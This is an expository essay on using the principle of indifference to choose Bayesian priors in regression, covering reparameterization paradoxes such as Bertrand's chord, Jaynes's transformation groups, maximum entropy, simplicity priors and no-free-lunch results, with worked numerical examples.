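# The Principle of Indifference as a Source of Priors in Regression, and Its Problems

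## The principle of indifference and what a prior does in regression

The principle of indifference is the rule that possibilities get equal probabilities when no evidence favours one over another. Regression means estimating an unknown function from noisy measurements of it, usually to predict its value at unmeasured inputs. A finite set of measurements never determines a function on its own, so prediction requires assumptions about which functions are plausible. Bayesian statisticians express those assumptions as a prior, the probabilities they assign before seeing the data. When they know too little about the problem to justify a particular prior, many use the principle of indifference to choose one.

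### Where the rule comes from

The idea predates its names. According to *The Principle of Indifference*, a short history, Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars conjectandi* (1713) treats the balls in an urn as equally likely to be drawn because there is "no reason why this or that ball should be drawn more readily". Laplace later built the theory of chance on "equally possible" cases, meaning cases about whose existence we are equally uncertain. A probability is then the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, he lists four equally possible cases for two throws of a coin with similar faces. Three contain a head, so the probability of at least one head is 3/4. He added that when cases are not equally possible, working out how possible each one is is "one of the most delicate points of the theory of chance".

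The older name, "principle of insufficient reason", is often credited to Laplace as well, and Mana (2016), in *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics*, repeats that attribution. The short history instead traces both the name and the first explicit statement to an 1886 book by Johannes von Kries. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought the name clumsy and replaced it. In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) states that if there is no known reason for choosing one of several alternatives over another, they have equal probability relative to that knowledge. Because the equality is relative to that knowledge, it describes a state of information and does not imply that the outcomes will occur equally often.

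Keynes then spent most of a chapter criticising the rule. He argued that having no ground for ranking either A or B above the other makes them equally probable only if their probabilities can be compared, and he denied that they always can. He also pointed out that finding "no reason" to favour one outcome requires a judgement about what is relevant. People treat black and white balls as equally likely because they have already decided that colour is irrelevant to the draw. If the black balls were iron, the white ones tin, and someone drew them out with a magnet, colour would matter.

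His repaired version has two conditions. The relevant evidence must be symmetrical between the alternatives, and there must be no alternative that we know how to split into smaller ones of the same kind. He added the second condition because, without it, different ways of dividing the same possibilities lead to contradictory probabilities.

### A list and a continuum

For a finite list of n alternatives, the rule assigns probability 1/n to each. Kass and Wasserman's reason, in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (1996), is that the uniform distribution is the only one that stays the same under every permutation of the list. Someone still has to decide what goes on the list, but renaming the items on it then only permutes them, which leaves equal probabilities unchanged.

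For a continuous quantity, such as a slope that could be any number between 1 and 100, the natural extension of the rule is a constant density, which gives intervals of equal length equal probability. But renaming the values can now change which intervals are equally long, not just reorder the alternatives. If one analyst records the slope and another records its logarithm, intervals of equal length on the first scale are unequal on the second, so the rule can't be applied until someone chooses a scale. Keynes reached the same difficulty from his second condition, because every interval contains smaller intervals and a continuum therefore can't be reduced to indivisible alternatives. His remedy for a point on a line was to divide the line into m segments of equal length and give each a probability of 1/m, which works only where there is an agreed unit of length.

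The change-of-variables formula shows what happens to a density under a new label. Let θ have density p(θ), and let φ be a smooth one-to-one function of θ. A small interval must keep its probability whichever label is in use, and therefore

p(φ) = p(θ) · |dθ/dφ|

With several parameters, the absolute value of the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives replaces |dθ/dφ|. Mana applies the formula to a flat density for θ on an interval. The density of φ = 1/θ is then proportional to 1/φ², and the density of ζ = log θ is proportional to e^ζ, so neither is flat. If the slope lies between 1 and 100, a flat density on the slope puts about 9% of the probability below 10, while a flat density on its logarithm puts 50% there. A flat density stays flat only when the derivative is constant, that is, when φ = cθ + d, as in a change from metres to feet.

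### Bayes' rule with three candidate functions

The usual regression model takes inputs x₁, …, xₖ and outputs

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + uᵢ

where f is the unknown regression function and the uᵢ are independent normal errors with mean zero and variance σ². Bakhvalov (2025), in *Solving a Machine Learning Regression Problem Based on the Theory of Random Functions*, starts from an easy version of the problem. Someone hands over a finite list of candidate functions fⱼ, with a prior probability pⱼ for each. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood, which is the probability (here a density) of the observed outputs if that candidate is the true function. Rescaling the products so that they sum to one gives the posterior, the probabilities after the data. With normal noise of known variance,

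posterior of fⱼ ∝ pⱼ · exp( −Σᵢ (yᵢ − fⱼ(xᵢ))² / 2σ² )

so a candidate loses weight as its squared misses add up.

Suppose the three candidates are f(x) = x, f(x) = x², and the constant f(x) = 1/2. Indifference gives each a prior probability of 1/3. There are two measurements, y = 0.1 at x = 0 and y = 0.8 at x = 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.2, so 2σ² = 0.08.

| Candidate | Heights at x = 0 and x = 1 | Sum of squared misses | Likelihood factor | Posterior | Height at x = 2 |
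|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 and 1 | 0.05 | 0.535 | 0.480 | 2 |
| x² | 0 and 1 | 0.05 | 0.535 | 0.480 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.044 | 0.039 | 0.5 |

The data lower the probability of the constant function from 33% to about 4%, but they don't help decide between x and x². Those two functions have the same values at both observed inputs, 0 and 1, so they have the same likelihood whatever the measurements turn out to be. A thousand more measurements at those inputs would still leave them equally probable.

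That tie matters at x = 2, where one function has height 2 and the other has height 4. Averaging the three heights by their posterior probabilities gives a prediction of 2.90. If the analyst had instead started with a prior probability of 0.6 on x and 0.2 on each of the others, the posterior probabilities would be 0.735, 0.245 and 0.020. The prediction at x = 1, where there is a measurement, would rise only from 0.98 to 0.99, but at x = 2 it would fall from 2.90 to 2.46.

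The same holds for any prior over functions. The likelihood depends on f only through its heights at the observed inputs, so two functions that agree there keep exactly the odds they had before the data. For a new input x′, the posterior for f(x′) comes from two ingredients:

p(f(x′) given the data) = ∫ p(f(x′) given f(x₁), …, f(xₖ)) · p(f(x₁), …, f(xₖ) given the data)

with the integral running over all possible heights at the observed inputs. The data enter only the second factor. The first factor, which links the observed inputs to the new one, comes entirely from the prior.

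A measurement at x = 2 would distinguish x from x², but anyone can build another rival that fits the data by adding a term that is zero at every observed input. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where the inputs 4, 8 and 11 have outputs equal to themselves. Both x and x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) fit all three points, but at input 0 the first equals 0 and the second equals 9. They point out that deductive logic forces no relationship between seen and unseen data, so any method that extrapolates has to assume one.

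### Parameters, and priors with infinite total

Most regression models replace the short list with a family of functions indexed by parameters. A straight line, f(x) = a + bx, has the parameters a and b. The prior becomes a density over the parameters, and Bayes' rule takes the form that Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, give for a general parameter θ:

p(θ given y) = p(y given θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(y given θ) p(θ) dθ

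If a parameter such as the slope can be any real number, a flat density over it integrates to infinity, however small the constant. Statisticians call such a density an improper prior. It gives the interval from 0 to 1 the same weight as the interval from 1 to 2, but it assigns neither a probability, because it is not a probability distribution. It can still be used in Bayes' rule, because the constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Mana requires the resulting posterior to have a finite integral.

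In simple cases it does. Sosa and colleagues work through n measurements of an unknown constant θ with noise variance 1 and a normal prior on θ with mean μ and variance τ². Writing ȳ for the average of the measurements, the posterior is normal with

mean = (μ/τ² + nȳ) / (1/τ² + n), variance = 1 / (1/τ² + n)

As τ grows and the prior spreads out, the posterior mean approaches ȳ and the posterior variance approaches 1/n. A flat improper prior gives exactly these limits, and one measurement is enough to make the posterior proper.

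For a straight line with flat priors on a and b, a single measurement leaves the posterior with an infinite total, because lines of every slope pass through any given height at x₁ and fit equally well. A second measurement at a different input makes the total finite. Restricting a and b to some huge finite range would also make it finite, but with only one measurement the answer would then depend on where the analyst put the limits. Kass and Wasserman point out more generally that a badly behaved posterior from an improper prior is a sign that the problem itself may be hard, and that a very wide proper prior is likely to cause similar difficulties.

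### The prior on functions behind a prior on parameters

Predictions concern the function's values, so the prior over functions is the one that matters. A prior on parameters induces a prior over functions, in which the probability of any set of functions is the prior probability of the parameter values that produce them. This induced prior can look very different from the parameter prior the analyst wrote down.

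Independent normal priors with mean zero and the same variance τ² seem to treat a and b evenly. Under these priors, the height f(x) = a + bx has mean zero and variance τ²(1 + x²), so its standard deviation is τ at x = 0 and about 10τ at x = 10. The covariance between the heights at x and x′ is τ²(1 + xx′). This is zero at x = 1 and x′ = −1, so a measurement at 1 gives no information about the height at −1. The heights at 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.95.

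These features depend on where the analyst put the origin. If the analyst instead writes the same family of lines as a′ + b(x − 10), with the same priors on a′ and b, the narrow place moves to x = 10 and the correlation between the heights at 1 and −1 rises from zero to more than 0.999. A flat prior on both parameters avoids this problem, because a′ = a + 10b is a linear change of coordinates and a flat prior stays flat under it. But all of these priors give zero weight to functions that are not straight lines, and no amount of data can change that.

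Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have brought indifference into regression in three ways:

- They put flat priors on the parameters of a chosen family, a practice that goes back to Gauss's argument for least squares.
- They put equal weight on every function from the inputs to the outputs, with no family of curves in between.
- They derive the prior over functions from symmetry. Bakhvalov, for example, requires that the prior stay the same when someone shifts or rotates the input axes or changes the scale, and adds the assumption that the random function is Gaussian. The indifference here is between equivalent descriptions of the problem, and it leaves room for some functions to be more probable than others.

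## Why the answer depends on how the problem is described

A flat density rarely stays flat when the same quantity is described in a different way. Critics of the principle of indifference have long used this fact to build puzzles in which the principle gives several answers to the same question. Regression has the same problem, because analysts can describe parameters and functions in many ways.

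### The cube, the mixture and the chord

A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 2 cm. What is the probability that the next cube has a side shorter than 1 cm? Schwarz explains in *Simplicity and indifference* that in this puzzle, from van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry*, a flat density on the side length gives 1/2, but a flat density on the volume, which lies between 0 and 8 cm³, gives 1/8. A flat density on the area of a face, which lies between 0 and 4 cm², gives 1/4. The event is the same in each case, because a cube with a side under 1 cm also has a face under 1 cm² and a volume under 1 cm³.

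The change-of-variables formula shows how the answers come apart. A flat density on the volume is 1/8 per cubic centimetre. Since V = s³, the density of the side length s is

p(s) = (1/8) · dV/ds = 3s²/8

which is zero at s = 0 and rises to 3/2 at s = 2. An analyst who starts from this density expects an average side of 1.5 cm, while one who starts from a flat density on the side expects 1 cm.

The same construction works for any smooth density g(θ) that is positive on an interval. Let φ be the probability that g assigns to values below θ. Then dφ/dθ = g(θ), so a flat density on φ is the density g on θ. Every such density is therefore flat in some parameterization, and the instruction to use a flat density rules out none of them until someone chooses the parameterization.

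In a puzzle usually credited to the mathematician Richard von Mises, a glass holds wine and water, and the ratio of wine to water lies between 1/3 and 3. What is the probability that the ratio is at most 2?

| Quantity with a flat density | Range | Same event in this label | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine/water | 1/3 to 3 | at most 2 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| Water/wine | 1/3 to 3 | at least 1/2 | 15/16 ≈ 0.94 |
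| Logarithm of wine/water | −1.10 to 1.10 | at most 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Wine as a fraction of the whole | 1/4 to 3/4 | at most 2/3 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |

Requiring a prior to treat the two liquids equally does not determine which prior to use. It rules out a flat density on either ratio, because swapping the names "wine" and "water" turns one ratio into the other. But a flat density on the logarithm of the ratio is unchanged, since the swap only reverses the logarithm's sign. A flat density on the wine fraction is also unchanged, since the swap turns the fraction into one minus itself. These two priors give similar probabilities here only because the range is narrow. If the ratio could lie anywhere between 1/1000 and 1000, the flat logarithm would give 0.55 and the flat fraction 0.67.

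The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known puzzle in 1889. If someone draws a chord at random in a circle, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle? If the circle has radius 1, the chord is longer exactly when its midpoint is less than 1/2 from the centre, so the question concerns only that distance, r.

| How to draw the chord | Quantity with a flat density | Density of r | Probability that r < 1/2 |
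|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | r | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pick two endpoints on the circumference | arcsin r | 2 / (π√(1 − r²)) | 1/3 |
| Pick the midpoint anywhere in the disc | r² | 2r | 1/4 |

Written this way, the chord puzzle has the same form as the cube puzzle. Bertrand concluded that the question was ill-posed. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel (2007) tries to eliminate the answer 1/4 on the grounds that all diameters share one midpoint, the centre, so choosing a chord by its midpoint gives the set of diameters probability zero. But all three densities in the table give r = 0 probability zero, so this objection doesn't separate the methods.

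### Regrouping a finite list

With a finite list of possibilities, there is no scale to choose, but someone still has to decide what counts as one possibility. Laplace used four equally possible cases for two throws of a coin and calculated a probability of 3/4 for at least one head. He also discussed a count he attributed to d'Alembert, in which the game stops at the first head, leaving only three cases: a head on the first throw, a head on the second, and no head. Treating these as equally possible gives 2/3. Laplace answered that a head on the first throw has probability 1/2 and the other two cases have probability 1/4 each, so the probability of at least one head is still 3/4.

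His answer relied on what people know about coins, but often there is no such knowledge. Schwarz imagines a murder committed by either the gardener, the butler or the cook, and gives each a probability of about 1/3. But a detective might first ask whether the murderer worked outdoors or indoors. If the detective splits the probability equally between those two options, and then between the butler and the cook, the gardener gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each.

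Regrouping the three candidate functions from the previous section changes the prediction. With a prior probability of 1/3 each on x, x² and the constant 1/2, the two measurements gave a predicted height of 2.90 at x = 2. Suppose the analyst instead divides the candidates into straight lines (x and 1/2) and curves (x²), and applies indifference first to the two groups and then within them. The prior probabilities become 1/4 for x, 1/4 for 1/2 and 1/2 for x², and the same measurements give a prediction of 3.26. As before, more data at the inputs 0 and 1 cannot remove the difference. Regrouping can also change how much, if anything, can be learned from the data about unseen inputs, which matters when the list contains every possible function.

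### Indivisible alternatives and clearly stated questions

Keynes required that no alternative be divisible into smaller ones of the same kind, and this works well for the coin. D'Alembert's list fails the test because a head on the first throw can be split into head-head and head-tail. The detective's "indoors" also fails because it covers two people.

The test works less well on regression models. "A straight line" splits into infinitely many lines, because the slope and height can take any value. Keynes handled continuous quantities by dividing them into equal segments, but the probabilities still depend on which quantity is divided. In the cube example, side lengths from 0 to 2 cm divide into two segments of 1 cm, and volumes from 0 to 8 cm³ divide into eight segments of 1 cm³. The first length segment and the first volume segment contain the same cubes, but one has probability 1/2 and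 the other 1/8.

For problems like the chord, Keynes advised stating the alternatives carefully enough that nobody confuses distinct problems. Louis Marinoff followed that advice in a 1994 paper, which Shackel discusses at length, by distinguishing seven versions of Bertrand's question, each with its own procedure for generating chords and its own consistent answer. Shackel quotes van Fraassen's objection that the principle was supposed to turn an incomplete description into a definite probability problem. If the problem already specifies which quantity gets the flat density, the principle is not needed.

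Shackel points out that, on a continuum, the principle can assign equal probability only to sets of equal size, so someone must first supply a measure, which is a rule that gives each set its size. The probability of a set is then its size divided by the size of the whole. Length is the obvious measure for numbers between 2 and 4, but chords are line segments, and the collection of all chords has no obvious measure of its own.

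Others have reached compatible conclusions. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, read the chord puzzle as a proof that probabilities assigned by indifference are not invariant under relabelling. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) points out that the principle has no rigorous formulation in measure theory, the standard mathematics of probability, so measure theory alone can't separate its valid uses from its invalid ones. The book instead formulates the principle within a system of inductive logic.

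### Jaynes and indifference between problems

The physicist Edwin Jaynes accepted that intuitions about which events are equally possible are unreliable. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) proposed applying indifference to whole problems, so that someone who starts out knowing the same things about two problems should use the same prior for both. To do this, the analyst lists the transformations that turn the problem into an equivalent one, which together form a transformation group, and requires the prior to keep its form under all of them.

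One of his examples is the unknown rate λ at which random events occur. Two observers have clocks that run at different speeds, so their rates differ by a constant factor, λ′ = qλ. If neither knows anything about the absolute time scale, both should use the same density function f. Consistency then requires

f(λ) = q · f(qλ)

for every q, and the solution is f(λ) ∝ 1/λ. This density is flat on log λ. It is also what Jeffreys' rule gives for a rate, a rule that becomes important for the parameters of curves. The symmetry has picked the label, but only because the observers agreed that changing the time scale leaves their problem the same.

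Jaynes (1973) later applied the method to the chord in *The Well-Posed Problem*. He imagined someone tossing long straws at a circle of radius R on the floor. Bertrand didn't specify the observer's orientation or the circle's size or position, so Jaynes required the answer not to depend on them. Let f be the probability density, per unit of area, of the chord's midpoint.

1. Turning the observer must not change f, so f depends only on the distance r from the centre.
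2. Now draw a smaller circle inside the first, with the same centre. Every straw that crosses the small circle also crosses the large one. The distribution of midpoints in the small circle must be a scaled-down copy of the distribution in the large one. This forces f(r) = q·r^(q−2) / (2πR^q) for some positive constant q. The probability of a long chord is then (1/2)^q. The two-endpoint method has no density of this form, so Jaynes rejected its answer of 1/3.
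3. Finally, shift the circle by a distance b while the straw stays where it is. If θ is the direction of the midpoint measured from the shift, its distance from the new centre is |r − b cos θ|. Corresponding sets of midpoints must have equal probability, which requires r^(q−1) = |r − b cos θ|^(q−1) throughout. Only q = 1 works, and the probability of a long chord is 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a 5-inch circle. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted the predicted distribution closely. Jaynes didn't think pure thought could guarantee such a result. He argued that any other distribution of straws would look different on circles in different places, and that producing those differences consistently would take more skill than an ordinary tosser has.

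Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, accepts Jaynes's calculation but shows that the same three symmetries also yield the other two answers. In one procedure, a player throws a dart and draws the chord whose midpoint is where the dart landed. If the circle shifts, the dart stays in place, so the player draws a different chord. In Jaynes's procedure, the chord is set by a straw that stays in place, and its midpoint changes. With the dart, invariance requires f itself to be constant over the disc, so q = 2 and the answer is 1/4.

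In Drory's other procedure, someone stands at the centre and spins a needle to choose a point on the circumference, then spins it again at that point to choose the chord's direction. Changes of scale impose no condition because the procedure uses only angles, and moving the circle imposes none because the person has to find the centre before starting. The only remaining condition comes from the freedom to measure each angle from any direction. It makes both angles uniform, so the answer is 1/3.

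So the requirement that position shouldn't matter has no definite mathematical form until someone says what stays fixed when the circle moves. Shackel makes a related objection. A straw lying across two neighbouring circles links a chord of one to a chord of the other, but Bertrand asked about chords of a circle, and nothing in his question makes that link. Drory also argues that the broom-straw experiment confirms an analysis of tossed straws but can't show that a random chord has to come from a tossed straw.

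Jaynes himself doubted that the method could settle the wine and water problem. He suspected that so much is unspecified there that no distribution satisfies every symmetry. Choosing just a few symmetries doesn't settle it either:

- Changing the unit for wine but not for water multiplies the ratio of wine to water by a constant. A prior that keeps its form under this change is flat on the logarithm, and the probability is 0.82.
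- Replacing a fixed amount of water with wine, in a glass of fixed volume, adds a constant to the wine fraction. A prior that keeps its form under this change is flat on the fraction, and the probability is 5/6.

Jaynes's 1968 paper derives a prior similar to the flat logarithm for an unknown probability of success θ. He imagined a population whose members hold conflicting beliefs about θ, and required that new evidence leave the overall distribution of beliefs unchanged. By Bayes' rule, each member multiplies the odds θ/(1−θ) by the same factor. The only density that meets the requirement is proportional to 1/(θ(1−θ)), which is flat on the logarithm of the odds. He added that the ordinary flat prior on θ suits someone who already knows that both success and failure are possible, so even for this one parameter the choice of prior depends on what the person knows.

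### Being indifferent about the procedure

Applying indifference to the unknown procedure for drawing the chord may not resolve the paradox. Equal weights on the three classic methods give (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/3 = 13/36, or about 0.36, but there are infinitely many other procedures. Shackel argues that averaging over all of them requires a measure on the set of probability distributions, and that because this set has no natural measure, the paradox recurs in the choice of measure.

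*Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) replies to the version of this argument in Shackel's 2024 book, *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*. For a stick thrown at a circle of radius 1, the chord's length depends on a position between 0 and 2, and each way of throwing corresponds to a density on that interval. Suppose a rule selects a density at random, and cutting the interval into equal cells and shuffling them doesn't change the rule. Then every cell has the same probability on average, whatever the rule's other details, so the average density is flat and the probability of a long chord is 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/3 for two pebbles thrown onto the circumference and 1/4 for one pebble thrown into the disc.

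This removes the need to find one correct rule for selecting densities, and to that extent it stops Shackel's regress. But "equal cells" already means cells of equal length. Sassoli de Bianchi proves that no probability distribution can stay the same both under these shuffles and under maps that stretch some parts of the interval and compress others. A distribution that stays the same under the shuffles must be flat. On the interval from 0 to 2, a flat distribution puts a quarter of the probability between 0 and 1/2. A map that compresses the part from 0 to 1 into the part from 0 to 1/2, and stretches the rest to fill the remaining space, raises that to half.

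Sassoli de Bianchi concedes that indifference, at any level, is always relative to a measure, or notion of size. Shackel agrees, but they draw different conclusions. Sassoli de Bianchi takes the measure from a physical model of the object thrown and calls the remaining problem solved. Shackel's book uses a more general principle about knowledge to restrict the principle of indifference to a narrower domain. Neither derives the measure from ignorance alone, and in regression there is often no thrown object to supply one.

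### Maximum entropy

Another of Jaynes's tools is the principle of maximum entropy, the rule of choosing the distribution with the most entropy among those that agree with the known facts. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and on a finite list it equals −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. If nothing is known beyond the list of n items, each item gets probability 1/n.

The maximum-entropy rule is more useful when there is some information. It can use a known average, for example, which indifference alone cannot. Jaynes considers an impurity atom that could occupy any of n equally spaced sites xⱼ in a crystal. Earlier experiments have shown that cos(kxⱼ) averages 0.3, where k is a constant. The maximum-entropy probabilities are then proportional to exp(0.63 cos(kxⱼ)), so the most favoured sites are about 3.5 times as probable as the least favoured.

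On a continuum, the obvious formula −∫ p log p changes when the label changes. Jaynes derived the continuous version by starting with a finite set of points and letting them become dense, which gives

H = −∫ p(x) log( p(x)/m(x) ) dx

where m(x) describes how densely the points fill each part of the range. This entropy stays the same under relabelling, because p and m change together. If the analyst knows only the range, however, the maximising distribution is m itself, rescaled to a total of one. For the cube, an m that is flat on length gives 1/2 and an m that is flat on volume gives 1/8. Jaynes recognised that m was just the old problem of finding a prior for complete ignorance, and he turned to transformation groups to find it.

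*Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Shackel and Rowbottom, 2019) concludes that maximum entropy handles the chord problem no better than indifference does, and that it creates a further paradox.

### Looking for a privileged label

The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed choosing between descriptions by applying indifference to whichever quantities are more basic, in the sense that they explain the others. In the cube factory, the length of the sides seems to explain the volume. But a customer may have ordered cubes of a certain volume, and an engineer may have worked out the sides from that, in which case the volume explains the sides. The proposal helps an analyst who knows how the cubes came about, but the puzzle doesn't include that information.

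Schwarz tries to use simplicity to identify the privileged description. He proposes that two propositions should get equal prior probability if they are equally simple and equally specific. The proposal builds on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, in which a hypothesis is a computer program that produces data. The complexity K of a hypothesis is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, and its prior weight is 2^(−K), so hypotheses of equal complexity get equal weight. Schwarz thinks this plausibly covers the gardener, the butler and the cook. But simplicity depends on the language used to describe the hypotheses, and he admits he doesn't know how to define the right one. He also says it is "completely unclear" what the proposal implies for the cubes.

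Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, accepts a prior of 1/n for each of n hypotheses but finds a flat density less convincing because it depends on how the hypotheses are labelled. He argues that Solomonoff's simplicity prior is invariant under both relabelling and regrouping. If a short program converts one label into another, a hypothesis needs only a slightly longer program under the new label.

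However, that invariance holds only up to a constant factor. Hutter counts an extra 100 bits of program length as a reasonable constant, and 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. This guarantee is useful for long data sequences, where a fixed factor eventually stops mattering, but it isn't enough to choose between 1/2 and 1/8 for a single cube. The prior also gives positive weight only to values that some program can compute, so it replaces the continuum with a countable list.

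### Accuracy in the worst case

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends indifference without appealing to symmetry. He scores a set of probabilities by its distance from the truth and recommends, for someone with no evidence, the probabilities whose worst possible score is best. With n alternatives and a common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, the penalty when alternative i is true is

(1 − pᵢ)² + Σ_{j≠i} pⱼ² = 1 − 2pᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ²

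The penalty is largest when the alternative with the lowest probability turns out to be true. Equal probabilities make the penalty 1 − 1/n whichever alternative is true. Any other assignment gives some alternative a probability below 1/n and increases the sum of the squared probabilities, so its largest penalty is higher.

The argument explains why an extremely cautious person might want equal probabilities. Someone willing to risk a bad score for the chance of a good one could reasonably choose something else. The argument also takes the list of alternatives as given. The safest probability for a small cube is 1/2 if the list is "side under 1 cm" and "side over 1 cm", but 1/8 if the list is eight equal intervals of volume.

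### Ignorance without a single distribution

All of these replies are meant to yield a single probability distribution. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, argues that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. He holds that a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in an outcome that might or might not happen as in each of the separate outcomes that make it up. Ordinary probabilities can't behave this way. If A and B exclude each other, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, so the three can be equal only if all are zero.

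Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, uses the number of words in *The Tempest* to illustrate the problem. Someone who spreads probability evenly over 20,000 possible lengths gives each one a probability of 1/20,000. Learning the true length then seems to confirm something very improbable, although the person had no reason to doubt that length in particular. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil with Indifference?*, similarly distinguishes uncertainty from risk. He thinks that being able to treat a proposition as a known risk is an achievement, and that indifference makes it too easy.

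Giving up equal probabilities altogether would also cause a problem. Shackel points out that someone who denied the principle could give the king of hearts and the ace of spades different probabilities in a pack known to be shuffled. Benétreau-Dupin's alternative uses a set of ordinary probability distributions instead of one, like a committee whose members each hold a distribution and update it by Bayes' rule. The committee believes only what all its members agree on. For the cube, a committee with one member for each of the three labels puts the probability between 1/8 and 1/2. With a member for a flat density on every positive power of the side length, the range would cover everything between 0 and 1.

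The set of all probability distributions satisfies Norton's conditions for ignorance, but it doesn't allow learning, because some of its distributions are so extreme that no realistic amount of evidence shifts them. Benétreau-Dupin therefore recommends "near-ignorance", a wide set that excludes such distributions. In one of his examples, the set contains three distributions over three alternatives, and each distribution assigns probability 0.9 to a different alternative and 0.05 to each of the other two.

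For the candidates x, x² and 1/2, this set of priors gives predicted heights at x = 2 from 0.75 to 3.73 before the data. After the two measurements at 0 and 1, the range is 1.94 to 3.88. The lower end rises because the constant function fits badly, while the upper end barely moves. If measurements at those two inputs continued until they ruled out the constant function, the range would settle at 2.11 to 3.89. More measurements there could not narrow it further, because x and x² are equal at both inputs, and its width would depend entirely on the choice of 0.9 and 0.05 as prior probabilities.

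## Equal weight on every function

The examples so far have used short lists of candidate functions that someone had to choose. An analyst could avoid that choice by giving every possible function the same prior probability. This prior is well defined when there are finitely many inputs and outputs, but an analyst who uses it can't learn anything about an unseen input, however much data there is.

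### Counting the functions that fit

Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs. A function assigns one output to each input, so there are kⁿ functions. Ebtekar and colleagues count how many remain after exact measurements at m of the inputs:

1. The measurements fix the outputs at those m inputs and leave k choices at each of the other n − m. So k^(n−m) functions fit the data.
2. Pick any unseen input x′ and any output y′. Requiring f(x′) = y′ fixes one more output, so k^(n−m−1) of the remaining functions satisfy it.
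3. That number is the same for every y′. Each output at x′ therefore has posterior probability k^(n−m−1)/k^(n−m) = 1/k, the same as before the measurements.

In the first section's example, which uses arithmetic modulo 19, n and k are both 19, and the three measurements at 4, 8 and 11 leave 19¹⁶ possible functions, or about 288 quintillion. Their outputs at input 0 divide them into 19 equal groups of 19¹⁵, or about 15 quintillion. The function f(x) = x is in the group with output 0, and its rival x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) is in the group with output 9. Noisy measurements also leave these groups with equal weight, because they only affect the relative weights of outputs at the observed inputs.

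Using a smaller family of functions does not solve the problem, because the family still has to be chosen. There are only 361 straight lines a₁x + a₀ in this arithmetic, and one of them fits all three points. But there are also 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, and the rival is one of them. Learning theory favors small families because a function chosen from one will probably do about as well on new data as on the data used to choose it, but this reason applies equally to the lines and the cubics.

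Equal weight on every function leaves out any connection between the outputs at different inputs. In *Leveraged Learning*, Chernowitz (2026) illustrates this with the smallest case, the four functions whose inputs and outputs are each 0 or 1. If all four have equal weight, learning that f(0) = 1 eliminates two of them, and the remaining two disagree about f(1). If the learner also knows that the function isn't constant, each output is still a 50–50 guess at each input before any data, but after learning that f(0) = 1, the learner can infer that f(1) = 0.

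More generally, let p be the prior probability that the function is constant, shared equally between the two constant functions, with the rest shared equally between the other two. For every p, each input has a 50% chance of output 1. After the learner sees f(0) = 1, the probability that f(1) = 1 is p. Equal weight on all four functions means p = 1/2, the only value at which learning one output does not change the probability of the other. Giving every function equal weight therefore assumes that the inputs are unrelated.

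### Learning the prior from past problems

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also applies when people defend a prior by saying that it worked on earlier problems, as they often do. Suppose we learn the whole function for each of N problems after finishing it, and we number the kⁿ possible functions. The series of problems is then itself a function, from the number of each problem to the number of its answer. If every such series has equal weight, the same proof applies, with N in place of n and kⁿ in place of k. Even if the answer to each of the first thousand problems was f(x) = x, all kⁿ functions are equally probable for the next one.

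They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. An infinite population of creatures contains every function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs in equal proportions, and each creature is born with one function. Each day the creatures receive an input, and only those whose output equals it survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor gives the right output for all three. When a new input arrives on the fourth day, 1 in 19 survives, the same fraction as on the first day. Selection works here exactly as Bayes' rule does, with the initial population as the prior, so it can't produce a useful bias that the initial population lacked.

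### Independent heights

In regression the outputs are usually real numbers, so equal weight on all of them requires a choice of scale and range. The counting result has a direct analogue that doesn't depend on that choice. Suppose the function's height at each input has some distribution, and the heights at different inputs are independent. In the prediction formula from the first section, independence turns the factor linking the observed inputs to a new input x′ into p(f(x′)). This factor moves outside the integral and the rest integrates to one, so the posterior at x′ equals the prior at x′.

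For example, suppose every height has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the measurement noise has standard deviation 0.2. A measurement of 0.8 at x = 1 raises the expected height there to 0.77 and reduces the height's standard deviation to about 0.2. At x = 1.001, the expected height is still 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The fitted function is a flat line with an isolated spike at each data point. A different distribution for the heights would move the flat line, but the data would still have no effect on it.

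### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s, extend this conclusion from Bayesian analysts to every method of prediction. Wolpert explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that all algorithms perform equally under a uniform distribution over problems. For supervised learning, which includes regression, performance here means the expected error at inputs outside the training data.

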